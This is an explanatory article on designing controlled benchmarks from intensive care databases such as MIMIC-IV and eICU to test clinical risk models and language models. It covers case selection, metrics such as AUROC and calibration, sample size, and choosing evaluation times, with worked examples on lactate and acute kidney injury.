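# Building controlled benchmarks from intensive care records to test clinical decision models

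## What a controlled clinical benchmark is

A clinical decision model is any program, from a small regression to a large language model, that turns a patient's record into a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommended action. Researchers usually test such a model on a natural cohort, meaning all of a unit's eligible patients over some period. In a controlled benchmark, the builder selects or alters cases to reveal one particular behaviour of the model, so the mix of patients differs from that of any real ward.

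Researchers build controlled benchmarks because rare patients hardly affect an average score. Suppose a model must predict, at every hour of an intensive care stay, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) set up this task on a large public database in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, and the correct answer was yes at 2.06% of the hours. A program that always answered no would be right almost 98% of the time without identifying any patient at risk. Better measures than accuracy expose such a program, but they are still averages, so a model can do well on them while failing a small group of patients for whom its advice would have mattered most.

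In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital on two standard sets of intensive care records. They made new test cases, mostly by taking the records of survivors with healthy readings and changing vital signs or coma scores to dangerous values. The models missed 66% of the injuries. One neural network put the risk of death near zero for 15 combinations of coma scores that indicate a severe injury. An ordinary test set would seldom reveal these failures, because researchers hold back only 10 to 15% of their data for testing, about 13% of the patients in the test set died, and any given extreme reading is rarer still.

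The 66% figure is good evidence that the models had not learned that certain values are dangerous, but it does not measure the share of patients they would miss in a hospital. A patient with one wildly abnormal vital sign and an otherwise perfect chart may be very unusual. The labels are also a limitation, because doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 constructed cases and the team labelled the rest from published normal ranges.

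### The records

An intensive care record is a long list of entries, most of them timestamped. Nurses chart heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and level of consciousness. The laboratory adds blood results, the bedside system logs each drug infusion and its rate, and clinicians write notes. Billing staff later add diagnosis codes, which are much less useful for timing. In the older database that Harutyunyan and colleagues used, the codes have no timestamps, so a researcher can see that a patient had pneumonia during a stay but not when it began.

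Most public work draws on two databases. The first is MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes the data, still listed version 3.1, from October 2024, in its download instructions of November 2026 (*2026 News*, 2026).

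A model trained on one hospital's records can learn that hospital's habits of measuring and treating along with the medicine. Johnson and colleagues de-identified the records by removing names and moving each patient's dates into the future by a random number of days. This preserves the intervals within a patient's record exactly, so two blood tests taken four hours apart remain four hours apart. However, two patients with stays in the fictional year 2130 may have come to the hospital a decade apart, so nobody can reconstruct the state of the whole ward on a given night. The team also deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values remain.

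The second database, eICU, covers many hospitals over a short period. *eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes more than 200,000 stays in 335 units at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Philips collected the data through a service that lets remote staff support bedside teams. Each kind of data reached the central store only if the unit had the right software connection, so a missing blood result may mean that nobody ordered the test or that the result was never transmitted.

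To use either database, researchers must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. In June 2026 PhysioNet warned of long delays in handling applications. People without credentials can use only samples such as PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo* (2023), which covers 100 patients and has no free-text notes. The agreement also forbids users to share the data with third parties, and PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) applies this rule to language models that run on someone else's servers. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service must verify that the provider does not keep the data, train on it or let anyone read it. In practice, this favours smaller models that a university can run itself.

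### The clinical terms

A few measurements and treatments appear in almost every benchmark on these data. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Lactate can build up in the blood for several reasons, including a shortage of oxygen in the tissues. A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, so a rising level suggests that the kidneys are failing. Mechanical ventilation is breathing with the help of a machine, and invasive ventilation does this through a tube in the windpipe.

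Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Researchers measure this organ failure with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which European intensive care specialists drew up in 1994 and published in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It gives each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain, kidneys) 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function. The points for circulation depend on mean arterial pressure and vasopressor use, and those for the kidneys depend on creatinine and urine output. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, sepsis begins when the score of a patient with an infection rises two or more points above baseline.

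*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* was published in October 2025 and drew on data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. It introduced new thresholds and added modern organ-support treatments to the score. Two benchmarks of sepsis patients may therefore include somewhat different people if their builders used different versions of the score.

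### The models

How a clinical decision model can be checked depends on its output. A risk predictor produces a probability, such as the chance of death in the next 24 hours, which can be compared with the outcome in the record. A treatment policy recommends an action. The policy in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, makes a decision for patients on ventilators every four hours for up to 72 hours, or at most 18 decisions per patient. Treatment policies are harder to check because the record contains only the results of what clinicians did, so the outcome is unknown when the policy would have recommended something else.

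Language models can do either job, and they can also read free text and answer questions in words. This flexibility creates a problem, because the answer may depend on how the question is phrased or on the model's own earlier answers, as well as on the patient.

### The measures

Most scores for a risk predictor are calculated from a table of counts. The made-up example below has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom die, and a model that raises an alert when its risk estimate passes a threshold.

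| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 80 of 170, or 47%. This is the figure a bedside nurse would notice, and it falls when the outcome is rarer, even if the model stays the same. Accuracy is 89%, but a model that never raised an alert would reach 90%.

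Each of these numbers is calculated at a single threshold. A lower threshold identifies more of the deaths but produces more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

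A model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani, 2020) reported an AUROC of 0.866 for its best model for predicting death in hospital from 48 hours of data. At a threshold that caught 90% of the deaths, specificity was about 61%, so the model would have flagged roughly four in ten survivors.

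AUROC also depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate leaves it unchanged, although every patient now appears half as likely to die. Calibration measures whether the estimates match how often the outcome occurs. In a well calibrated model, one tenth of the patients given an estimate of 10% go on to have the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that their logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk of death, while their neural networks looked reasonably calibrated.

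An average over patients can stay nearly the same while individual predictions change. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reports that giving a language model its own previous risk estimate along with the current data barely changed AUROC, from 0.545 to 0.541, but made the estimate worse in 46% of follow-up assessments and better in 30%.

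### Broad suites and controlled benchmarks

Until the late 2010s, research groups selected their own cohorts from the databases and defined their own tasks, so nobody could tell whose model was better. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a common test for intensive care that everyone could run, as the ImageNet competition had been for image recognition. They took 42,276 stays from MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012 and preceded MIMIC-IV, and defined four tasks that use 17 clinical variables to predict death in hospital, death within 24 hours, remaining length of stay, and which of 25 conditions the patient had. They set aside 15% of the patients for testing. A year later, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues applied the same four kinds of task to eICU, with 73,718 patients from many hospitals.

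*MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025), a more recent suite, covers only sepsis, using 35,239 stays from MIMIC-IV that meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. Models predict death and length of stay from the first six hours of data. They also use a window that rolls forward through the stay to predict whether the patient will need a vasopressor or go into septic shock within 24 hours. The benchmark defines septic shock as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg despite at least two litres of fluid in the previous 12 hours, with a need for vasopressors and lactate above 2 millimoles per litre.

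Suites like these rank models well on a broad population. Their cohorts are nearly natural, with patients in roughly the proportions that the hospital saw, and a better score usually means a better model for the typical patient. But their builders exclude some patients, and these choices can change the scores. Huang and colleagues, for example, left out patients who died soon after admission.

These benchmarks are much less useful for explaining a score. In the sepsis suite, the AUROC of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, rose from 0.810 to 0.927 on the vasopressor task once it received data on treatments. The model may have become better at anticipating who will need a vasopressor, or the gain may reflect that patients already on one tend to stay on it. The score alone cannot separate the two. Harutyunyan and colleagues found the same limit when they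 plotted their best model's hourly predictions. Its AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.91, but for a few patients it did not predict a high risk even in the last hour before death.

A controlled benchmark departs from the natural mix of patients in order to isolate one behaviour. Zeng and Zhang paired 1,000 patients who went on to invasive ventilation with 1,000 similar patients who did not, a half-and-half mix that no unit would have. *CLIR-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about irregularly timed clinical measurements, goes further by editing the decisive evidence in a case so that the correct answer changes. The models changed their answers less than 1.2% of the time. An ordinary accuracy score on unedited cases would not reveal this, because a model can often guess the right answer from what is usual for such patients.

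The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. In the 2019 suite, a channel-wise network, which first processes each vital sign separately, beat a standard recurrent network on all four tasks, and recurrent networks as a group beat linear models. When Pias and colleagues tested the same types of model on patients with a single dangerous vital sign, the channel-wise network recognised 22% of the cases and plain logistic regression 38%. With several dangerous signs at once, the channel-wise network recognised 69% and logistic regression 6%. A hospital choosing between them would want to consider which of these patients it is more worried about, but the suite's ranking doesn't show which model is better for each group.

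The order of choices in building a controlled benchmark matters because each one constrains those after it. The builder starts with the behaviour to test and picks a case family, a group of cases with a common clinical pattern that could expose that behaviour. The builder then sets the evaluation time, the moment in the stay at which the model must answer, and the prediction horizon, the period after that moment in which an outcome counts. Only then can the builder choose the feature set, the facts given to the model, because it must exclude anything the hospital learned after the evaluation time. The next step is to assign the reference label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The builder can then change one fact in a real case, hold the rest fixed and work out whether the correct answer should change. Finally, the builder calculates what scores on this deliberately unnatural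 mix of patients imply for a hospital with a natural mix.

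## Choosing the behaviour to test and the patients who can show it

Most controlled benchmarks start from a worry about a model. For example, a doctor might suspect that a model's risk estimate stays low whenever blood pressure is normal, whatever the other results show. That worry is too vague to test because it does not specify the patients, the other results or the size of error that would matter.

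Another difficulty is that a normal blood pressure does indicate a better prognosis. Ranzani, Monteiro and colleagues (2013), in *Stratifying septic patients using lactate*, sorted 1,948 patients with sepsis at ten private hospitals in Brazil by whether their lactate was above 4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and whether their blood pressure stayed low despite adequate fluids.

| Signs | Patients | Alive after 28 days |
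|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,018 | 69% |
| High lactate only | 162 | 53% |
| Persistent low pressure only | 549 | 53% |
| Both | 219 | 38% |

Among the patients with high lactate, those without low blood pressure survived more often, so a good model should give them a lower risk than patients with both signs. Giving them the same risk as patients with neither sign would be an error.

The worry can be stated as two testable hypotheses. The first is that, among patients with normal blood pressure, the model's risk estimates are no higher when lactate is at least 4 mmol/L than when it is below 4. The second, which describes a milder fault, is that among patients with high lactate, the model misses a larger share of those who later deteriorate when their blood pressure is normal than when it is low. A model that adds one percentage point of risk for high lactate would contradict the first hypothesis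 but could still fit the second. The builder should write down both hypotheses before running the model, because afterwards it is tempting to keep only the comparison that gave an interesting result.

### Why the pattern needs a clinical reason

A builder could search a model's past errors, without a doctor's help, for groups of patients on whom it did badly. This is a reasonable way to find suspected weaknesses, provided the builder then tests them on new patients and a clinician can explain why the pattern should matter. Such a search nearly always finds something. If the builder checks 200 groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about ten groups will look like weaknesses in a model that has none. Other findings will be real but will reflect how the hospital keeps records, as with the blood results that never reached eICU's central store, and will not interest a clinician.

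High lactate with normal blood pressure can be a sign of shock, a failure of the circulation to keep the tissues supplied. Doctors traditionally defined shock by low blood pressure. *The Predictive Value of Clinical Signs to Identify Shock* (Noitz, Preining and colleagues, 2025) explains that this definition misses occult (or cryptic) shock, in which the tissues are short of blood although the pressure is normal or even high, and that treatment may start late without the usual warning. A European task force recommended in 2014 that doctors should not require low pressure to diagnose shock. *Back to Basics*, a review of how to recognise sepsis, adds that the risk of death climbs steeply once lactate passes 4 mmol/L, and that these patients may be more ill than they look.

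The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) suggest measuring lactate in adults with possible sepsis and repeating the test to guide treatment if the result is high, both based on low-certainty evidence. For septic shock, they recommend a target mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, with moderate certainty, which makes 65 mmHg a natural cutoff. But for patients aged 65 or over they suggest a range of 60 to 65 mmHg, so a fixed cutoff at 65 mmHg would put some older patients who are on target into the low-pressure group.

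The idea also applies outside sepsis. *Beyond Blood Pressure*, a review of shock caused by heart failure, describes a staging system that separates patients with abnormal pressure or flow from patients whose tissues are undersupplied. Lactate is a key marker for telling the two groups apart.

A serious objection is that lactate does not measure shock directly. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* reviews evidence that lactate can rise in sepsis without any shortage of oxygen, because stress hormones speed up its production. *A hypoperfusion context may aid to interpret hyperlactatemia* warns that giving more fluid and drugs to patients whose lactate is high for such a reason can harm them. A benchmark builder can therefore say that patients with high lactate and normal blood pressure are at high risk, which the Brazilian figures support, but not that all of them are in shock or need fluid. This limits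 what the benchmark can treat as the correct answer for these patients.

Official definitions are a poor guide to choosing the patients here. The review *Sepsis* explains that Sepsis-3 requires both a vasopressor to maintain blood pressure and a lactate above 2 mmol/L for septic shock, whereas older definitions accepted low pressure or high lactate alone. Selecting patients by the current definition would exclude everyone with a high lactate who did not need a vasopressor, and they are the patients of concern here. The lactate threshold is also open to dispute. *Failure to Clear Intermediate Lactate Levels in Ward Patients* reports that the Sepsis-3 panel lowered it from 4 to 2 mmol/L in a non-unanimous vote, creating an "intermediate" group between 2.0 and 3.9 mmol/L.

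### Inclusion rules and the lactate example

The next task is to write rules precise enough that another researcher would select the same patients from the same database. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* shows roughly how much detail this requires. Its MIMIC-IV cohort contains adults with sepsis who started a vasopressor, and includes only each patient's first intensive care stay. The baseline lactate is the result closest to the start of the vasopressor, from six hours before to one hour after, with ties broken in a fixed order. The researchers could not reconstruct how much fluid patients had received, so they used their own working definition of the group and did not claim to reproduce the official one.

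Each rule also excludes patients, sometimes in ways the builder did not intend. That study required a second lactate result, so its main analysis could not include patients who died before the second test or who improved so quickly that nobody repeated it. Requiring even one result can exclude patients. In *Prognostic value of hyperlactatemia in infected patients admitted to intensive care units*, 3,259 of 3,766 consecutive patients had a lactate measurement on admission, so a rule that requires one would drop about 13% of them. Where doctors order the test only for patients who worry them, the rule would drop many more, and the remaining patients would be sicker than the rest of the ward.

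The lactate example, an invented benchmark with made-up numbers, illustrates how to build one. Its builder takes intensive care patients aged 18 or over who have a recent lactate result and are not receiving a vasopressor. A vasopressor can hold a failing patient's blood pressure above 65, so a "normal" pressure on the drug means something different from the same pressure without it. The builder then sorts the eligible patients into four non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws 100 cases at random from each.

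| Stratum | Mean arterial pressure | Lactate | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 65 mmHg or more | below 4 mmol/L | 100 |
| Low pressure only | below 65 mmHg | below 4 mmol/L | 100 |
| High lactate only | 65 mmHg or more | 4 mmol/L or more | 100 |
| Both signs | below 65 mmHg | 4 mmol/L or more | 100 |

The third row is the case family of interest, and the other three are for comparison. If a model gave low estimates to everybody, its low estimates for patients with high lactate but normal blood pressure would not show that blood pressure had influenced them. Under the rules, a pressure of exactly 65 counts as normal and a lactate of exactly 4.0 counts as high. The builder must still choose how many hours count as "recent", and must choose this together with the time at which the model has to answer.

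### Ways of drawing the cases

The invented lactate example draws equal numbers of patients from each stratum. The simplest alternative is a random sample of all eligible patients. This keeps the ward's own proportions, so apart from chance, the model's scores directly estimate what it would do there. However, a random sample includes few patients from rare groups. In the Brazilian hospitals, 8% of the septic patients had high lactate alone, so 400 random cases would include only about 33 of them, and getting 100 would take about 1,200 cases.

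Sampling equal numbers from each stratum gives each group the same precision, but it makes the overall share of any condition in the benchmark meaningless, because the builder set it. It also removes the link between persistent low pressure and high lactate. In Brazil, 29% of the patients with persistent low pressure had a high lactate, against 14% of the other patients, whereas in the lactate example the figure is 50% for both. The builder can therefore tell whether a model responds to low pressure or to high lactate, which tend to occur together on a real ward. But a model that had learned the real link, and used low pressure as a hint when lactate was missing, would gain nothing from that hint here. To have any chance of undoing these effects later, the builder must record how many eligible patients each stratum contained before sampling.

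Another method is to match controls, pairing each patient who had the outcome with a similar patient who did not, perhaps one of the same age and in the same unit. Zeng and Zhang chose their unventilated patients in this way. Matching removes easy explanations for a good score, but it also removes the predictive value of whatever the builder matched on. Suppose that 70% of the patients who die and 40% of the survivors are over 60. A model that looks only at whether the patient is over 60 has an AUROC of 0.65 in this population. (In a random pair of one patient who died and one survivor, the chance that only the patient who died is over 60 is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and half of the ties adds 0.23.) After matching on age, 70% of both groups are over 60 and the same model scores 0.5, even though age predicts death in the original population as well as before. A matched benchmark can therefore show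 what a model adds beyond age, but it will understate the performance of a model that uses age sensibly.

Controls can also be too healthy. To be certain that the negative cases are negative, a builder may pick only patients with no abnormal results, and then almost any model will separate the two groups. Noitz and colleagues compared 86 patients in shock with 231 critically ill patients who were not in shock, all from one resuscitation unit in Austria. A fast heart rate, sweating and an altered mental state did not predict shock, since other illnesses cause them too. The shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) was above 0.8 in 77% of the patients with shock, but also in 36% of those without. All these signs would probably have separated the groups much better if the controls had been stable patients.

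The same choice arises in the low-lactate strata of the lactate example, where a patient at 3.9 mmol/L counts as low. Leaving out everyone between 2 and 4 mmol/L would sharpen the contrast, but it would also remove the patients doctors themselves are unsure about. It seems better to keep these patients and report their results separately.

### Scenarios written by clinicians: CliniCARE-Bench

The remaining method is to have clinicians write a question and then find real patients it applies to. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026), by a team mostly at the company Scale AI, did this with MIMIC-IV. Clinicians wrote 25 scenarios in 14 specialties. Each is a question that a hospital might ask when reviewing a past stay, such as whether staff treated a dangerous potassium level in the right order. Two clinicians checked every scenario and revised its rules. The tested systems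 are language models with software tools for searching the patient's record, and they must choose among four answers: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, and indeterminate because the evidence is medically ambiguous.

For each scenario, the team listed the eligible records and used simple rules to sort them into provisional yes, no and indeterminate strata. To keep straightforward cases from dominating the score, the team then sampled 30 patients per scenario across the strata, for a total of 750 cases. The provisional strata did not influence the final answers.

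In one scenario, the question is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The scenario uses the criteria of KDIGO, an international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease.

1. Find the time of the scan itself, which may be hours after the doctor ordered it.
2. Set the patient's baseline creatinine. This is the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is none, use the admission value. If that is missing too and the record documents chronic kidney disease, estimate a baseline from a standard formula.
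3. Look at every creatinine value in the 48 hours after the scan. A rise counts if any value is at least 0.3 mg/dL above baseline or at least 1.5 times baseline.
4. Answer yes if there is such a rise and the patient does not have end-stage kidney disease or long-term dialysis.
5. Answer no if there are at least two values after the scan and none shows such a rise, and the patient has neither long-term dialysis nor advanced chronic kidney disease (stage 4 or worse).
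6. Answer "lack of data" if there is no baseline, if the time of the scan is unclear, or if there are too few values to be sure that the peak was not missed.
7. Answer "medically ambiguous" if the patient is on long-term dialysis or has end-stage disease, because the thresholds do not apply, or if earlier creatinine values jumped about so much that no baseline is reliable.

The third step requires every value because an injury may not show in the first reading. For example, a hypothetical patient might have a baseline of 1.0 mg/dL, a reading of 1.1 ten hours after the scan and 1.4 at forty hours. The correct answer is yes, but a system that checked only the first reading would answer no. By design, a single high value can prove an injury, but a single normal value cannot rule one out. The question covers only whether an injury followed the scan, not whether the scan caused it.

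Readers can check written rules like these and may find gaps. Under the current rules, a patient with stage 4 kidney disease, a steady baseline, two readings and no rise does not meet the conditions for any of the four answers.

Three language models from different companies labelled the 750 cases by applying the full rules to each one and voting. All three gave the same answer on 556 cases. On 183 they split two to one, and the majority answer was used. On the remaining 11 they gave three different answers, and clinicians decided. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 75 cases with the three models' reports in front of them. They agreed with all 46 unanimous answers in the sample and with 18 of the 24 majority answers. If that 75% agreement held for all 183 split cases, about 46 labels, or 6% of the benchmark, would differ from a clinician's judgement. This estimate is rough because the sample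 was small and two clinicians reviewing the same case agreed with each other only 80% of the time. One of the voting models, GPT-5.5, was also among the systems tested and ranked first.

Across the 16 systems, accuracy ran from 65.3% (Qwen 3.7 Plus) to 76.1% (GPT-5.5). Claude Opus 5 scored 75.6%, and the best open-weight model, GLM 5.2, scored 73.6%. Every system gave definite answers too readily. When the correct answer was one of the two indeterminate ones, the systems answered with a definite yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases. They made the opposite error, calling a case indeterminate when the record supported a definite answer, in 7% to 17%. In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had sampled, so the record could neither confirm nor exclude an infection there. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite answer, most of them with high confidence.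 When the team stopped crediting correct answers reached by a forbidden shortcut, such as relying on a billing code alone, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling furthest, from 72.7% to 57.9%.

Most benchmarks leave out undecidable cases and so could not have shown this readiness to commit. This one includes them because it sampled across strata, and Chatrath and colleagues state that the resulting mix does not estimate how often these outcomes occur in practice. The 76% accuracy therefore does not predict the share of chart reviews the system would get right in a hospital. The published error rates imply that about 150 of the 750 cases ended with an indeterminate label, only 27 of them because of medical ambiguity, so scores on the medically ambiguous cases are imprecise.

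Written scenarios can test only what their writers thought of. If a model fails in a way that no clinician expected, the 25 questions may not reveal it.

### How the choice of patients moves the score

Accuracy varied much more between scenarios than between systems. Averaged over all 16 systems, it was 91.7% on a scenario about end-of-life care and 37.1% on one about scoring the severity of pneumonia. That gap is 55 points, compared with 11 points between the best and worst systems overall. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first, or tied for first, on at least one scenario. GPT-5.6 Luna, twelfth overall, did best on the kidney injury question.

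The same effect appeared earlier in ordinary prediction models. In *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, a framework first released in 2023, van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) ran the same types of model on several intensive care databases while varying the definitions. One task was to use the first 24 hours of data to predict death. On HiRID, a Swiss database, they first excluded stays shorter than 30 hours, and their five types of model had AUROCs between 0.840 and 0.849. When they excluded only stays shorter than 24 hours, every model improved by at least 0.03, and the AUROCs were between 0.872 and 0.882. The added patients included people who were already dead or dying at the time of prediction, whose outcomes are easy to predict. The six-hour change in the exclusion rule affected AUROC more than the choice between logistic regression and a transformer.

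Their comparison of three published definitions of sepsis, all applied to MIMIC-IV, is more striking still.

| Definition of sepsis | AUROC, boosted decision trees | AUROC, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Seymour and colleagues, adapted | 0.759 | 0.792 |
| Moor and colleagues | 0.724 | 0.809 |
| Calvert and colleagues | 0.622 | 0.892 |

The recurrent network did best under the definition where the decision trees did worst. The gap between the two types of model was 3 points under one definition and 27 under another, so the choice of definition could make the network look slightly better or much better.

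Van de Water and colleagues wrote that definitions often, though not always, matter more than the type of model. For predicting kidney injury hour by hour in MIMIC-IV, a recurrent network scored 0.907 and logistic regression 0.771, a difference due to the model rather than the cohort.

More recent work also supports this, although less directly. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) compares a new intensive care model with published scores and warns that differences in cohorts, variables and time windows make a direct comparison infeasible. In cancer data, *TRAPS* (2026) found that three models all reached an AUROC of about 0.80 for predicting targeted therapy in prostate cancer, and fell towards chance in breast and lung cancer. The models did not differ significantly on that task in any type of cancer, but the type of model did matter for predicting survival. Cancer records are quite unlike intensive care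 records, so the *TRAPS* results are only supporting evidence.

### How many cases are enough

A score from a small group of cases is uncertain. If a model is right on a share *p* of *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Cases | Margin if accuracy is 50% | Margin if accuracy is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 points | ±16.4 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±9.0 points |
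| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±4.5 points |
| 750 | ±3.6 points | ±3.3 points |

With 30 cases, a measured accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from the mid-50s to the mid-80s. On the kidney scenario, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, a difference of one patient. When Chatrath and colleagues compared pairs of systems on individual scenarios, the order was the reverse of the overall ranking in 30% of comparisons, and the two systems tied in another 13%. Some of this must reflect real differences in skill, but 30 cases are too few to say how much.

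Two systems that answer the same cases can be compared more precisely than the table suggests, since only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. But small benchmarks rarely establish rankings. Chatrath and colleagues compared all 120 pairs of systems this way on a subset of 148 cases. Eleven differences were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about six, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

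The margin of error on a score depends on how many cases enter it. In the lactate example each stratum has 100 cases, but sensitivity is calculated only from the patients who had the outcome. If 47 of the 100 died, matching the 28-day death rate for high lactate alone in the Brazilian hospitals, the margin on sensitivity would be about ±14 points. Over a shorter period, fewer patients would die and the margin would be wider. A builder who cares about sensitivity should therefore base the size of the family on the expected number of outcomes.

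The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but several snapshots of one patient are not. If a patient's lactate is high at 8:00, it is probably still high at 12:00, and a model that misjudged the first snapshot will probably misjudge the second. The correlation ρ measures how similar the results are within a patient, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With *m* snapshots per patient, *n* cases are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if ρ = 0.5, 100 cases from 20 patients, five each, are equivalent to about 33 independent cases, and the margin of error grows from ±10 points to ±17.

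Patients from one hospital resemble each other too. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) measured how much a model gains from training on other patients from the hospital where it is tested. On raw intensive care data, the gain in AUROC was about 0.076 in one experiment and 0.074 in another. A benchmark built from a single hospital, such as any built from MIMIC-IV, cannot be used to measure how much of a model's score depends on this gain, however many cases it has.

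Asking a model about the same case several times does not help either, because repeated runs measure how consistent the model is but add no patients. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on the 148 cases. All three runs gave the same wrong answer on 14% to 21% of the cases, depending on the system.

The usual remedy is to take one case per patient. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) selected a single hospital admission for each eICU patient and then the earliest intensive care stay within it. When the researchers trained models on eICU, they split the data by hospital, so no hospital supplied both training and test patients. Taking only the first stay leaves out readmissions, when patients may be sicker. Builders who want several snapshots per patient can calculate the margin of error by resampling whole patients.

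The invented lactate example uses one case per patient. Otherwise, a patient whose lactate rose from 3 to 5 during a stay could appear in two strata, and comparing those strata would partly mean comparing the same people with themselves.

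## Fixing the moment at which the model is tested

A patient's lactate may be 5 mmol/L at noon and 2 mmol/L the next morning, so the hour the builder chooses determines the patient's stratum. It also determines how hard the task is. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that a widely used sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.47 on the same hospital stays, depending on which of its predictions they counted.

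### One patient's timeline

A builder must set the evaluation time, the prediction horizon and the look-back window, which is the period before the evaluation time that supplies the model's data. Some builders also leave a gap between the evaluation time and the start of the horizon. The table shows a test on an invented patient with a 24-hour look-back window, a two-hour gap and a 24-hour horizon.

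| Hour of the stay | What happens | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The patient arrives in the unit | Look-back window opens |
| 23.5 | A nurse draws blood for a lactate test | |
| 24 | The model must answer | Evaluation time |
| 24.3 | The laboratory releases the lactate result | Too late for the model to use |
| 24 to 26 | | Gap |
| 26 to 50 | | Prediction horizon |
| 35 | A doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics | |
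| 37 | The patient meets the criteria for sepsis | The correct answer is yes |

The gap gives staff time to act on an alert and prevents the model from being credited for predicting an event that is already under way. However, events that fall inside the gap are hard to score. If this patient had met the criteria at hour 25, counting the case as a "no" would penalise a correct warning, and dropping it would mean selecting patients by an event that had not yet happened when the model was tested. Builders who want a gap should probably keep such cases and report them separately.

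A longer horizon contains more outcomes and so gives a more precise score, but it changes what the score means. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* reviews the scoring systems that hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. In the review, 39% of the studies that developed a score and 52% of those that validated one counted outcomes over 30 days or the whole hospital stay. Models built this way identify people who are generally unwell, according to the review, which recommends a horizon of a few days at most.

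### Four places to put the evaluation time

The simplest choice is a fixed hour after admission. *Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in its CriticalWindow-24 benchmark, which contains 65,366 admissions from MIMIC-IV and 157,883 from eICU. The model receives data from the first 24 hours in intensive care and predicts death in hospital. Staff always know how long a patient has been in the unit, so a hospital could run the model at this point. Testing every patient at the same hour also prevents the model from using the timing of the test to distinguish patients who die from those who survive.

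The inclusion criteria for CriticalWindow-24 set no minimum stay. A patient who died at hour 10 can therefore be a case, and the model then uses records of the patient's last hours to predict, at hour 24, a death that has already happened. Van de Water and colleagues saw this effect when they included shorter stays in the Swiss data.

*Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used the same hour more carefully. It compared ways of converting hospital records into input for transformers, giving each model the first 24 hours of a hospital stay to predict what happened between hours 24 and 48. For outcomes such as starting mechanical ventilation, it excluded patients who had already had the outcome by hour 24. This rule is fair because anyone at the bedside at hour 24 could apply it.

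A second design tests the model at repeated checkpoints. *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on MIMIC-IV patients every four hours from admission to hour 48, 13 checkpoints in all. At each one, the model has access only to the patient's data up to that hour and a summary of its own earlier decisions. It lists the conditions it suspects, raises any alerts and chooses between continued monitoring and escalation.

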